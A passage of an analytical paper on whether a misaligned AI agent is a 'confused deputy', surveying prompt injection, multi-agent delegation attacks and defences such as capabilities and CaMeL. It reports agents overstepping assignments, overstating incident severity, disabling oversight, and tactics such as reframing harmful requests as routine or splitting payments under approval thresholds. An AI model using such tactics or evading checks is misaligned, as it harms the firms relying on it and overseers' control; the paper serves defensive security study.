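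Calling the misaligned agent a confused deputy also runs into a logical problem. An agent is a confused deputy only if the requester lacks a permission that the agent holds. If the agent is also the requester, the pair (agent, bank) must be both in R and missing from it. The argument can succeed only if the agent can be divided into a part that asks and a part that acts.

### A misaligned agent that uses a deputy

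The logical problem disappears when there are two agents. Suppose the firm splits the work between an intake agent, which reads the inbox and writes summaries, and a finance agent, which alone has the payment tool. Staff approve bills in the intake agent's summaries, and the intake agent passes the approved bills to the finance agent for payment.

Now suppose the intake agent is misaligned and tries to get computing time for itself. It can't call the payment tool itself, but it can send the finance agent a message that gives a computing company's account number and an amount, and describes the bill as approved. The finance agent has handled many genuine requests in the same form from the same sender, so it calls the payment tool, and the bank pays.

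The finance agent is a confused deputy under every definition discussed so far. It has authority that the intake agent lacks, and it unintentionally uses that authority for the intake agent, since as far as it can tell it is paying an approved bill. It meets both clauses of Rajani and colleagues' definition, because the money would have gone to another company if the intake agent had named one, and the intake agent could not have paid anyone by itself. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, (finance agent, bank) is in R but (intake agent, bank) is not.

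The finance agent would make the same payment whatever the intake agent's motive. It would receive the same message from an agent that an attacker had hijacked, or from a loyal one that had mixed up two lists of bills. Similarly, the compiler at Tymshare would have made the same mistake if a customer had typed BILL by accident.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the same pattern without mentioning an attacker or a motive. An agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues note that the pattern can also defeat processes that don't involve AI, but they think language models are particularly susceptible because developers don't generally train them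 to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

They also mention a variant in which the agent that lacks permission creates a new agent to do the forbidden thing. The new agent is unlikely to notice anything wrong, because its creator wrote its instructions. This can work only on a platform that gives new agents permissions their creators don't have, so one could equally call the platform the confused deputy.

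Siu and colleagues state that their March framework doesn't fully cover delegation between agents. It has no rule for how authority passes from one agent to the next. Surapani and colleagues do provide for delegation, with one layer for the agent that plans the work and another for the sub-agents it uses. They also keep a record of who gave authority to whom, separate from the record of where each piece of information came from. At the firm, the information record would show that the payment request came from the intake agent, and the authority record would show that nobody had given that agent the right to spend money.

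This argument is much stronger than the one about unauthorised sources, but it applies to fewer cases. In the chain, the finance agent is the confused deputy and the misaligned agent takes the role of the customer. A misaligned agent that already holds the payment tool doesn't need a deputy, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

### What studies of delegation have measured

If agents trust each other's requests as readily as Reid and colleagues suggest, a misaligned agent could easily get other agents to do what it asks. The experimental results are mixed.

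In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of four agents to work on a database of emails. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which gathered information. A Validator then approved or rejected the proposed action, and an Executor, the only agent that could change the database, carried out approved actions. The team ran the full set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times.

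In one attack, a routine that forged approvals replaced the Validator. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe action. When it also had to check each action against a separate policy, it carried out none, even though the approvals were still forged. Signatures on the approvals made no difference when the attacker had the signing key, since a signature can prove who approved an action but not that the signer had any right to approve it.

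Most of this follows from the experiment's design. The forged approvals came from a script, and the unprotected Executor accepted any approval, so the attack didn't require persuading a language model. The experiment still illustrates that motive is irrelevant, because a hijacked Validator and a misaligned one could have sent the same approvals.

The results were quite different when a real model had to judge a forged approval. Safin and colleagues planted a false claim that the action had already passed review in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator, running on a mid-sized open model, blocked every unsafe action, even with the other checks switched off. But it treated the claim as suspicious and also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. When the team added a filter that removed such claims before they reached the Validator, the Validator blocked only 7% of the legitimate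 tasks but approved about 4% of the unsafe ones, which the policy check then stopped. The forged approval had apparently made the Validator stricter.

*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) likewise found that telling an agent a task already has approval had no dependable effect, because the results varied with the wording, the model and the set of scenarios. In the study, one model planned and another executed, using 30 invented harmful scenarios and others from existing tests. A prompt that made the executing model sceptical sharply reduced its compliance. Rewriting the harmful request as ordinary operational work was more effective, and made models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families more compliant in both sets of scenarios, while Claude was comparatively resistant. A misaligned intake agent might therefore do better to present its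 computing bill as routine than to say that a manager had approved it.

Other studies start with an agent that has already gone wrong and measure how much it can then do. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They concluded that none of the four prevents confused deputy attacks by default. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent and judged the others from their code or specifications. In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent that had inherited its parent's full credentials could take all 8,100. With credentials limited to its own task, it could take 1.5 on average. The larger number follows directly from giving the sub-agent full credentials, and both authors work for VotalAI, which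 sells a product to address this problem. But the simulation shows that what a compromised sub-agent can do depends heavily on the credentials its parent gives it.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats actions that go against the delegated task and delegation without limits as one authorisation problem. Muruaga tested a system that tracks authority from one agent to the next by inserting a harmful tool call just after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than relying on an attack to fool the model. The evaluation covered 3,154 test cases. On the 949 taken from AgentDojo, the tracking reduced the agents' success at their assigned tasks by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings. Because the test doesn't specify what caused the harmful call, the method would suit a misaligned model as well as a hijacked one, although the test cases come from collections of attacks.

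There is less evidence about what agents do to one another when nobody scripts their behaviour. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider added instructions to an editable document that an agent called Ash treated as its constitution. Ash tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also gave another agent a link to the document, unprompted. Any agent that followed the link would have received the outsider's instructions on Ash's recommendation. Ash was hijacked, not misaligned, but the case shows that a corrupted agent can pass on its instructions without further help from the attacker.

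Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied agents with no attacker involved. Two copies of a model each prepared a software release on shared machines. Each could technically cancel the other's jobs, but its written assignment covered only its own work. In some runs, each agent's reward depended on outperforming the other. No agent interfered when the prompt didn't list cancelling the other's jobs as a possible action, even though the tool for it was available. In competitive runs where the prompt did list it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 20 of 52, and in all 52 when the prompt also explained what cancelling would achieve. For DeepSeek V3.2, the numbers were 3 and 48. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of their 100 runs, mostly on grounds of harm and fairness, and much less often because the work belonged to someone else.

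These agents overstepped their assignments without using a deputy. But a second experiment by Kanchi includes behaviour much closer to the chain at the firm. Each agent had to resolve a security incident, and a queue gave a scarce slot to the incident with the highest severity rating. When a defence stopped the agents from touching each other's incidents, some overstated the severity of their own, and the queue took the slot from the other agent. Kanchi counts five such misreports in the 240 defended runs, and in one of them the other agent missed its deadline as a result.

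Kanchi doesn't use the term, but the queue fits the definition of a confused deputy. It had the power to reassign the slot, which the agent by then lacked, and it used that power because the agent entered a false rating. Entering the false rating was also a value attack, since the agent was entitled to enter a rating and only the content was wrong. There are only five cases, and the agents weren't misaligned in the full sense, because their instructions told them to compete. Still, the cases show that an agent can misuse a deputy without an attacker directing it.

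### Dividing one agent into two parties

The chain suggests a way to bring the single invoice agent, which holds the payment tool itself, back under the concept. The model only produces text, and the surrounding software holds the credentials, so we can treat the model as the requester and the software as the deputy. R then contains (software, bank) but not (model, bank), which removes the contradiction. The case also meets the two-clause definition, because different text from the model would have sent the money elsewhere, and the model could not have paid anyone without the software.

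The engineers Dantuluri and Sundi already regard the model in every agent as untrusted, and they want software outside it to decide what the agent may do. Their reason is prompt injection, but the boundary between the model and that software is the same whether a bad request began in an attacker's email or in the model.

Extending the concept to misaligned agents lets a firm ask in every case whether someone with the right to authorise this use of its authority did so. The firm can ask this whether the agent is acting on a trainee's request, a paragraph in an invoice, a message from another agent or its own plan, and it doesn't have to determine the model's goals. Siu and colleagues similarly say in their July paper that checking whether an authenticated source authorised the objective would deal with both task drift and agentic misalignment. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of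 agents that operate computers, also groups failures by their relation to the user's intent. It uses the term "misaligned actions" both for actions that follow an attacker's instructions and for harmful ones caused by the agent's own faulty reasoning.

This extension requires assuming that an agent's reasoning is a source separate from the deputy that acts on it. There is a real boundary between the model and the software, and engineers can inspect every request that crosses it. But the firm installed the model to decide which requests to make. If the right to make those decisions amounts to a right to spend the money, then (model, bank) is in R after all, and the model has abused its own permission.

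Siu and colleagues seem to put the boundary inside the model. They describe the cooking agent that copies its weights as treating its own reasoning as if that reasoning had the authority to command. This description works best when the agent writes its reasoning down, because the text becomes an input to the next step and I(a) can return it. But training may give a model an objective that it never writes down, and Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on. I(a) can return only inputs, so it can't return an objective that exists only in the model's weights. In that case, the same network holds the objective and chooses the action, and no request passes from one party to another.

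## The case that an agent with its own objectives is not a confused deputy

Opponents of extending the term "confused deputy" to agents with their own objectives think doing so loses what made the concept useful. Hardy's compiler was doing its job when someone else misused its authority, and engineers could fix the problem by giving it a way to keep the authority of its two principals separate. An agent that buys computing time because acquiring it is one of its own objectives has not confused one principal's authority with another's, so it needs a different fix. Much of this argument extrapolates to AI agents from papers that discuss only ordinary software.

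### The compiler's good intentions

In Hardy's account of the fault, the compiler intended to use the right authority for each file but "had no way of expressing these intents".

A compiler has no intentions, so Hardy was describing what its programmers built it to do, and they had built it well. Separate sections of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so an engineer could specify whose permission each should use. Hardy's remedies all depend on this separation. The system call for switching hats lets a program specify a choice already made in its code, and a capability does the same with less trouble.

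Suppose the firm offers its misaligned invoice agent the same help. Its software could require the agent to name the authority behind each payment, with "bills that staff have approved" as the only option. The agent would name that authority and pay the computing company. If the firm replaced the bank password with a capability to the account, the agent would use the capability to make the same payment. Neither remedy prevents the payment, because both help a deputy keep two authorities apart, and this agent has only one, the firm's, which it uses for something the firm doesn't want. The firm could have other software check each payment against a list of approved bills, but that would be a way of policing the agent rather than helping it.

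Rajani and colleagues also describe confusion as a mistake, in which the deputy "thinks that it is acting on its own authority" when it is acting on an attacker's. This suggests a test: correct the mistake and see whether the deputy behaves. The compiler passes, but the misaligned agent fails because it could know exactly whose authority it was using and still misuse it.

The test is less clear for a hijacked agent. Nobody has shown that a hijacked model mistakes a stranger's paragraph for an order from the firm. It may represent the paragraph as a stranger's and make the payment anyway. If a confused deputy must hold a mistaken belief, the hijacked agent may not be one either, though most opponents of the extension would want to count it as one.

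### A program with no place for an attacker

The two-clause definition from 2016 represents the adversary by a blank in the program, which the adversary can fill with code. It does not refer to beliefs.

Rajani and colleagues point out in four of their examples that a program without a blank for the adversary's code has no confused deputy attack. Showing that the adversary has control requires changing his code and seeing a protected item change. Without a blank, there is no adversary code to change, so the first clause, no adversary control, holds automatically.

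One of the four is the value attack without the attacker. A privileged deputy still copies an item that outsiders can write to into one they can't, but no outsider's code runs beforehand. The deputy's instruction is the same as before, but the case no longer counts as a confused deputy attack.

The firm's inbox leaves a blank, since anyone can write to it. But in the misaligned case, the agent buys the computing time whatever the invoices contain. An outsider could change every word in the inbox without changing the purchase, so the first clause holds for that payment. The purchase would even satisfy information flow integrity, a stricter rule that Rajani and colleagues discuss, under which nothing that outsiders can write to may affect a protected item. However, their programs are far simpler than a language model, and real misbehaviour might well depend on what the agent had read. An outsider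 could then sometimes trigger it, and the two failures would be harder to tell apart.

Supporters of extending the term to agents with their own objectives can still call the surrounding software the deputy and say that the model tricks it, but the model is then in the attacker's role. Opponents can accept this, and can also accept that a misaligned intake agent might deceive a finance agent, because they deny only that the misaligned agent is the confused deputy.

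Some security researchers make the same distinction when they decide what to study. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a classification of threats to agents, covers agents that break their constraints and hide it, but only where an adversary induced the behaviour, somebody planted it, or an attacker could exploit it. It does not treat general alignment failures as attacks. The condition that an attacker could exploit the behaviour is broad, because an attacker might exploit almost any bad tendency he knew of.

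### Acting for someone on purpose

Rajani and colleagues found that their first definition was too strict. The compiler in their version also writes the customer's bill, and a customer who submits a longer program may be charged more. The customer therefore influences the billing file without having the right to write to it, so the definition counts honest billing as an attack.

Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a stretch of code as endorsed, which declares that the party whose authority the code uses is willing to act on someone else's behalf there. The revised definition tests only the runs of code between endorsed stretches. It therefore excludes the billing code, which is endorsed, but still counts the old attack, because the code that writes the compiled program wherever the customer asks is not endorsed. They say the point is to distinguish a confused deputy from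 one "acting on an attacker's authority on purpose".

This account of what "confused" means supports the view that an agent with its own objectives is not a confused deputy. A finance agent that pays a false bill because the bill looks genuine is a confused deputy. If the agent had evidence that the bill was false and paid it to help the intake agent, most people would call it an accomplice. An agent that pays for its own computing time is also acting on purpose, but on its own behalf.

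The formal device of endorsement supports the opponents less. An endorsement has to come from the party whose authority the code uses, which here is the firm, and the firm never agreed to buy computing time. The opponents also could not say that the firm endorsed all of the agent's payments by installing it to make them. The revised definition ignores endorsed code, so it would then ignore the payment to the attacker as well, and the hijacked agent would no longer be a confused deputy. The distinction between confusion and purpose supports the opponents, but its formal version does not exclude the misaligned agent.

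### A permissions test that the payment passes

Engineers often look for confused deputies by comparing permissions. Quarkslab, a security firm, gives the example of a medical assistant that answers patients' questions and starts to reveal other patients' records. Quarkslab calls this an authorisation flaw and warns readers not to look for the root cause in the assistant's written instructions. The root cause is the gap between the assistant's permission to read every record and each patient's permission to read only her own.

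An employee of the firm who is allowed to make payments asks the agent for a summary of the new invoices, and the misaligned agent buys computing time instead. A check that compares the employee's permissions with the agent's would allow the payment, because both may use the bank account.

Suppose that a trainee with no right to make payments had asked for the summary instead. The agent would have acted as it did before, but this time it would have had a right that its user lacked. Limiting the agent to its user's rights would have prevented the purchase. The result of the comparison therefore depends on who asked for the summary, not on the agent's conduct.

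The hijacked agent also passes the same comparison when the employee is allowed to make payments, but in that case the firm can instead check the rights of whoever wrote the text that led to the payment. The misaligned agent's payment has no such author. If the firm treats the agent as the author, it compares the agent's rights with themselves, so the payment also passes under the second clause of the 2016 definition.

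Checking permissions can also miss a problem that is spread over many actions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of tool calls that are each authorised but together exceed what anyone meant to authorise. Suppose the firm requires a second signature for payments over £500. The agent could make twenty payments of £450 to the computing company, spending £9,000 without a second signature. Chu has an attacker in mind, but the definition doesn't mention one and fits a misaligned agent just as well. A cap on daily spending would limit the loss, and enforcing it wouldn't require knowing whose authority the agent had used.

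### Trojan horses and confinement

Hardy also mentions a problem that resembles a misaligned agent more closely than the confused deputy does. A customer who runs the compiler lends it his own permissions. Hardy notes that Trojan horses exploit this, and he calls them "the companion problem". A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful for its user while secretly using his permissions for something else. If Tymshare's compiler had been one, it would have compiled the customer's code and perhaps also copied his private files for whoever wrote the compiler.

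In the confused deputy case at Tymshare, the customer used the program's authority against the program's owner, whereas a Trojan horse uses the user's authority against the user. The firm lent its invoice agent authority over a bank account, and the agent used it against the firm, so the misaligned agent is more like a Trojan horse.

But whoever writes a Trojan horse intends its hidden behaviour. Chu gives an example in which an adversary fine-tunes a financial adviser model to behave well until a certain code string appears in its instructions. The string is absent during testing but present in the live system, where the model begins to nudge clients towards particular securities. The misaligned invoice agent was trained by developers who wanted it to be useful to firms, not by an adversary, so it is at most an unintended Trojan horse.

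Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how to use any program that one has no reason to trust, whether or not it contains hidden instructions. A customer wants to run a service that belongs to someone else. Even if the system prevents the service from accessing anything he hasn't given it, Lampson sees two ways it could still harm him. It could leak his data to its owner, or it "may not perform as advertised".

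Lampson devotes the paper to leaks. The service could hide data in the amount of the bill, since its owner receives a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson proposes that the customer determine everything that goes into such channels. He admits that letting a customer set his own bill looks absurd, but says that industrial purchase orders work in much this way.

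He says the other injury, bad results, seems to have no general technical solution "short of program certification". The only consolation he offers is that bad results leave the customer with evidence for a claim, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

The purchase of computing time is an injury of this second kind. The firm deliberately gave the agent the payment tool, and the agent did not perform as advertised. As Lampson would expect, the bank statement shows what happened. If the agent instead slanted its summaries so that staff approved more spending on computers, the evidence would be much weaker, because nobody would have an honest summary for comparison. Lampson's remedy for leaks doesn't help much. If the firm fixed the payee and amount of every payment in advance, the agent could not misdirect the money, but it would have nothing left to decide.

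The same gap remains half a century later. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that treats every tool result, every plugin and the model itself as untrusted. The software was designed with hijacking in mind, and the paper concedes that a hijacked model "can still do damage within its grant", meaning the permissions a human has given it. That limit doesn't depend on why the model misbehaves.

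Confinement is the older idea that best matches an agent with its own objectives, because the customer distrusts the program itself, whatever its motives. However, confinement does not explain why a service would fail to perform as advertised.

### The malicious insider

Many people give that account by comparing the agent to a disloyal employee. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, urge the US government to adapt its precautions against such employees to the AI models it uses for sensitive work. The memorandum comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network. It breaks insider risk into two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. Models increasingly have such access, and in experiments they have taken actions that would amount to leaks, sabotage or theft inside an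 agency. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, though they add that misbehaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will misbehave in use.

An agent with its own objectives resembles an insider, who, unlike a confused deputy, can cause harm without an outside accomplice or a missing permission check. The insider's access is legitimate, and the harm comes from how he uses it.

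Pistillo and colleagues also answer the complaint that a model can't be malicious. The official US definition covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice isn't necessary. But this makes the category wide enough to include both hijacked and misaligned agents. An employee who opens a fraudulent attachment is an unwitting insider, and by the same standard so is the hijacked invoice agent. Only the malicious insider, who has a motive, resembles the misaligned agent in particular.

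American guidance quoted in the memorandum gives his motives as "personal benefit" and "a personal grievance". Investigators can look for these in people, and a good manager might notice a clerk's gambling debts or grudge about a promotion and talk to him, but an invoice agent has no debts or career. For AI models, Pistillo and colleagues propose testing, monitoring and controls that would hold even if a model tried to cause harm. None of these measures requires knowing the model's motive.

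Chu calls the human analogy "precise". In Chu's account, the most dangerous insiders have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, so they seem loyal and pass every audit until conditions change. These insiders are not driven by greed or grievance, and they resemble a misaligned agent more closely than a thief does. However, Chu offers no evidence that they are the most dangerous kind. Chu also concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an insider, which is a much stronger claim than the analogy supports. The claim is true only because Chu defines the agentic insider as one that behaves correctly under evaluation, and this definition doesn't establish that all real misaligned models would do so.

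*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes a 2025 statement by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that models that turn against their principals behave like a "previously-trusted coworker or employee" who suddenly starts working against the company. When a trusted employee turns, something in his life has usually changed. A model's weights are the same on the day it writes an honest summary and the day it buys computing time. Unless its stored memory has changed, the difference lies in the situation, and its good record shows only that earlier situations did not bring the behaviour out. Replacing one copy of the model with another therefore does not remove the problem the way dismissing a dishonest employee does, and other firms may be running the same model.

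Most incidents may not involve anything like malice. WorkOS's *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026) accepts that agents resemble insiders in their access but argues that the comparison "breaks on motive". It reports that Google DeepMind reviewed a million records of agents at work and found that most incidents came from overeagerness. WorkOS sells access software and is reporting the review second-hand, so the finding deserves some caution. If it is right, the typical offender is an agent that exceeds its instructions to get the job done.

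An agent's motive may not matter much to someone securing a network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends studying AI agents as possible attackers, usually directed by a human or another AI system. It notes that the vast majority of this work would also help if a model began attacking without direction. That is a good reason for a firm to borrow methods from insider security, which it can do without thinking of its agent as a person with a grudge.

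### The economist's principal-agent problem

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for trouble between someone who delegates work and someone who does it. The agent has interests of his own and knows things that the principal doesn't. Shareholders face this problem with managers, and voters with politicians. A salesman who reports ten visits when he made six is exploiting his employer's absence.

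The principal-agent problem differs from misalignment, although both seem to start with an agent that wants something else. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) shows that in the economic theory, conflicting interests are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the problem. They are not sufficient because, in the idealised model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes it worth his while to serve her, even though he would rather not. They are not necessary because an agent with exactly her interests can still do what she doesn't want when one of them lacks information that the other has.

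In one respect, this describes the firm's position better than the insider comparison does. The firm installed the agent to avoid reading every invoice, so it can't easily check whether the agent has read them properly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers the objection that developers might remove this imbalance because they can examine the inside of software, unlike that of an employee. It replies that observing a model's internal states would not ensure a reliable inference about its intent, and that monitoring costs money, so some imbalance would probably remain.

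The weak point is the contract, which a human agent keeps because he wants the pay or fears losing the job. The firm could write in its instructions that careful summaries earn a bonus, and this might affect the model's output, since models learn from the writing of people who care about bonuses. But the theory depends on a steady response to such incentives, which the firm has no reason to expect from the model. Developers do use numerical rewards in training, but those rewards change the model's weights and are not wages that the finished agent could lose by misbehaving.

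*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* answers a version of this objection with mechanism design, the study of rules that lead agents to make helpful choices even when the designer doesn't fully know their preferences. But these rules still have to appeal to some preference, and a designer who doesn't know a model's preferences, which may be nothing like a person's, would have to guess which inducement works. Complete information about the invoice agent would be valuable because the firm could use it to block the payment or replace the model, without relying on a contract.

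The law that supports human contracts is missing too. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent is not an agent under common law, though some scholars disagree. The *Restatement of Agency*, a standard American summary, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but qualifies this with "at present". While that view prevails, the firm can't sue its agent for disloyalty and can only look for a person or company to hold responsible.

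The principal-agent problem also doesn't distinguish misaligned agents from loyal ones, for much the same reason as the official definition of an insider. It covers loyal agents that act on bad information, so it would cover the finance agent that paid a false bill in good faith.

### Whether the agent has objectives at all

All of these comparisons assume that the misaligned agent has a goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, warns against assuming this too easily. It compares research on "scheming" models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and thrilled researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers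 had been unknowingly cueing the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in experiments where the prompt supplies the goal. In one, researchers told a model to make public transport more efficient and to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then found information that its developers wanted something different, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This is worrying, but the model was pursuing a goal that the researchers had given it in very strong terms. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions, a clear statement of which more ordinary explanation the results would rule out, and less "mentalistic language".

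The paper accepts the risk that a model can learn unwanted behaviour when developers specify its rewards badly. It also notes that agents already form goals nobody stated, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. The paper predates the newest experiments.

The computing bill could have several such explanations. In training, the model may have earned rewards for finishing long jobs, and extra computing time may always have helped. It would then keep acquiring computing time at a firm where nobody needs it. Chu lists this kind of error, known as goal misgeneralisation, among the failures that require no attacker. Or the firm's standing instructions may say that a summary must never be late, so when the server was slow that morning, the agent bought time on a faster one. In that case the agent isn't misaligned, because the firm set the objective, even though the firm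 would have rejected the means.

Calling computing time the agent's own objective is still useful if it helps people predict what the agent will do. Suppose the firm removes the payment tool, and the agent signs up for a free trial with the computing company, then asks an employee for a credit card. People could predict both steps if they thought the agent was trying to get computing time, but not if they thought only that it had misused the payment tool. Predicting them this way doesn't require any claim about what the agent feels or wants in a human sense. If the purchases stop as soon as someone rewrites the instruction about late summaries, there was no need to describe the agent as having an objective of its own.

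Doubts about whether models have objectives somewhat weaken the argument from the deputy's good intentions, since anyone who won't attribute intentions to a model shouldn't attribute them to a compiler either. But the argument still works without mentioning intentions. The compiler's code selected the right task, writing debugging output for a customer, but the system applied the wrong permission to it. In the invoice case, the system applied the permission it was supposed to apply, but to a task the agent should not have selected. Hardy's remedies change how a system matches permissions to tasks, so they can fix only the compiler's problem.

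The argument from the missing adversary does not depend on whether the agent had its own objectives. Even if the purchase came from a badly specified reward or a careless sentence about late summaries, no outsider's text or request caused it.

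## Which defences against hijacking also restrain a misaligned agent

Some defences against hijacking limit what an agent can do, whatever it has read. These could also restrain a misaligned agent, as long as something other than the misaligned model enforces the limit. A defence that works by blocking outsiders' text would not have stopped the purchase of computing time if no such text caused it.

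### Separating authorities and capping them

A capability helps an honest deputy keep its principals' authorities apart, as in Hardy's remedy for the compiler. It also caps the deputy's authority, because a program can use only the capabilities it holds. Keeping authorities apart requires the deputy's cooperation, since the compiler had to use the right capability for each file, but the cap does not. A compiler whose only capability in SYSX was for STAT could not have damaged BILL, even if its programmers had wanted it to.

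Rajani and colleagues prove that no code in their formal language, even malicious code, can change an item in memory without enough authority to write to it.

Capabilities and ordinary access control, which checks permissions each time code writes, both limit code to the writes it has authority to make. But Rajani and colleagues say that access control offers no defence against confused deputy attacks. The compiler had authority to write to BILL, so a permission check would have allowed the write. A system can therefore enforce this limit perfectly and still contain a confused deputy.

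A misaligned model is like harmful code, in that the firm can't rely on it to use each permission only for the task it was granted for. The firm can therefore only limit the model's total permissions.

To see how much each defence limits what an agent can do, suppose the firm gives both the hijacked and the misaligned invoice agent the jobs of summarising new invoices and paying bills that staff have approved.

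### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can train a model on documents that contain instructions and reward it for continuing the user's task. They can also mark outside text as data, which helps the model tell which instructions to follow.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested extra training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. Before the training, 4.24% of attacks succeeded. Training on example answers reduced this to 0.91%, and further training on comparisons between better and worse answers reduced it to zero. The share of users' tasks that the model completed under attack rose from about 25% to 28%.

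The attacks in that test had rarely worked in the first place, and a larger model trained against injection did much worse on the subtler attacks of Gong and colleagues.

This defence relies on trusting the model itself. Even perfect training of this kind would only produce a model that never takes orders from strangers, and the misaligned invoice agent already behaves that way.

A model that follows its developers' instructions more reliably might also follow a rule against spending without approval. That could reduce task drift and perhaps help with some misaligned models, but the firm would be relying on the model whose conduct is in doubt. Muruaga says a model can ignore prompts such as "always ask before deleting", so an approval rule written in a prompt is not equivalent to one that outside software enforces.

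### Dropping privileges while the agent reads

David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, which puts the limit outside the model. While an attacker's invoice is in the agent's input, the agent has only a supplier's rights, so it can't make payments from the firm's account.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper offers six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees. In one example, a user asks an agent to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email the information to the accounts department. In a careless design, a malicious file could instruct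 the agent to read other files and send them to the attacker. In the safer design, called map-reduce, a separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. Another model then writes and sends the email.

An attacker can still trick the first model into approving his file. But he could have done that with an ordinary fake invoice, so under the two-clause definition he didn't need a deputy.

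Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten worked designs, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineering agent. They argue from how each design is built rather than from attack statistics. If untrusted text can't reach the point where a model chooses an action, the attacker's wording can't influence that choice. They accept that an agent built this way can no longer take on arbitrary tasks.

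Only some of the patterns would restrain a misaligned agent. In the action-selector pattern, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. If the firm's list contains "summarise the new invoices" and "pay the bills on the approved list", even a misaligned model can't choose to buy computing time. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and software holds it to the list. An attacker's invoice can't add a payment because the model reads it after the list is fixed, but a misaligned model can include a payment when it writes the list. Context minimisation, which deletes the user's own words from the input once they are no longer needed, protects against instructions in the user's message but doesn't restrain a model that acts on its own objectives.

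David C's rule restrains a misaligned agent only some of the time. While the agent is reading suppliers' invoices, it can't buy anything, whatever it is trying to do. But when an employee tells it to pay the approved bills, and the only text in its input comes from her, it has her rights, including use of the bank account. The rule is based on the assumption that the danger comes from the text the agent reads. It relies on the software that records who wrote what, and also on the model itself whenever nobody with fewer privileges has written to it.

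### CaMeL and the trusted planner

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who explains the connection in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name and never sees their contents.

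DeepMind researchers found a flaw in having a privileged model plan the steps and a quarantined model read the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. In this kind of attack, called a value attack, the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

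CaMeL deals with it in three steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and a value that depends on others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

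(CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its "capabilities" are these labels on data.)

The labels are a form of provenance tracking, which Rajani and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to capabilities. They prove that provenance tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, with fewer restrictions than capabilities need. Their full version, unlike their simpler one, also tracks the adversary's influence over which branch of the program runs, and it needs none of the restrictions.

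*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the CaMeL design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner writes out every branch before anything appears on the screen, so an attacker can't add steps. The attacker can still mislead the model that looks at the screen, and so influence which planned branch the agent follows.

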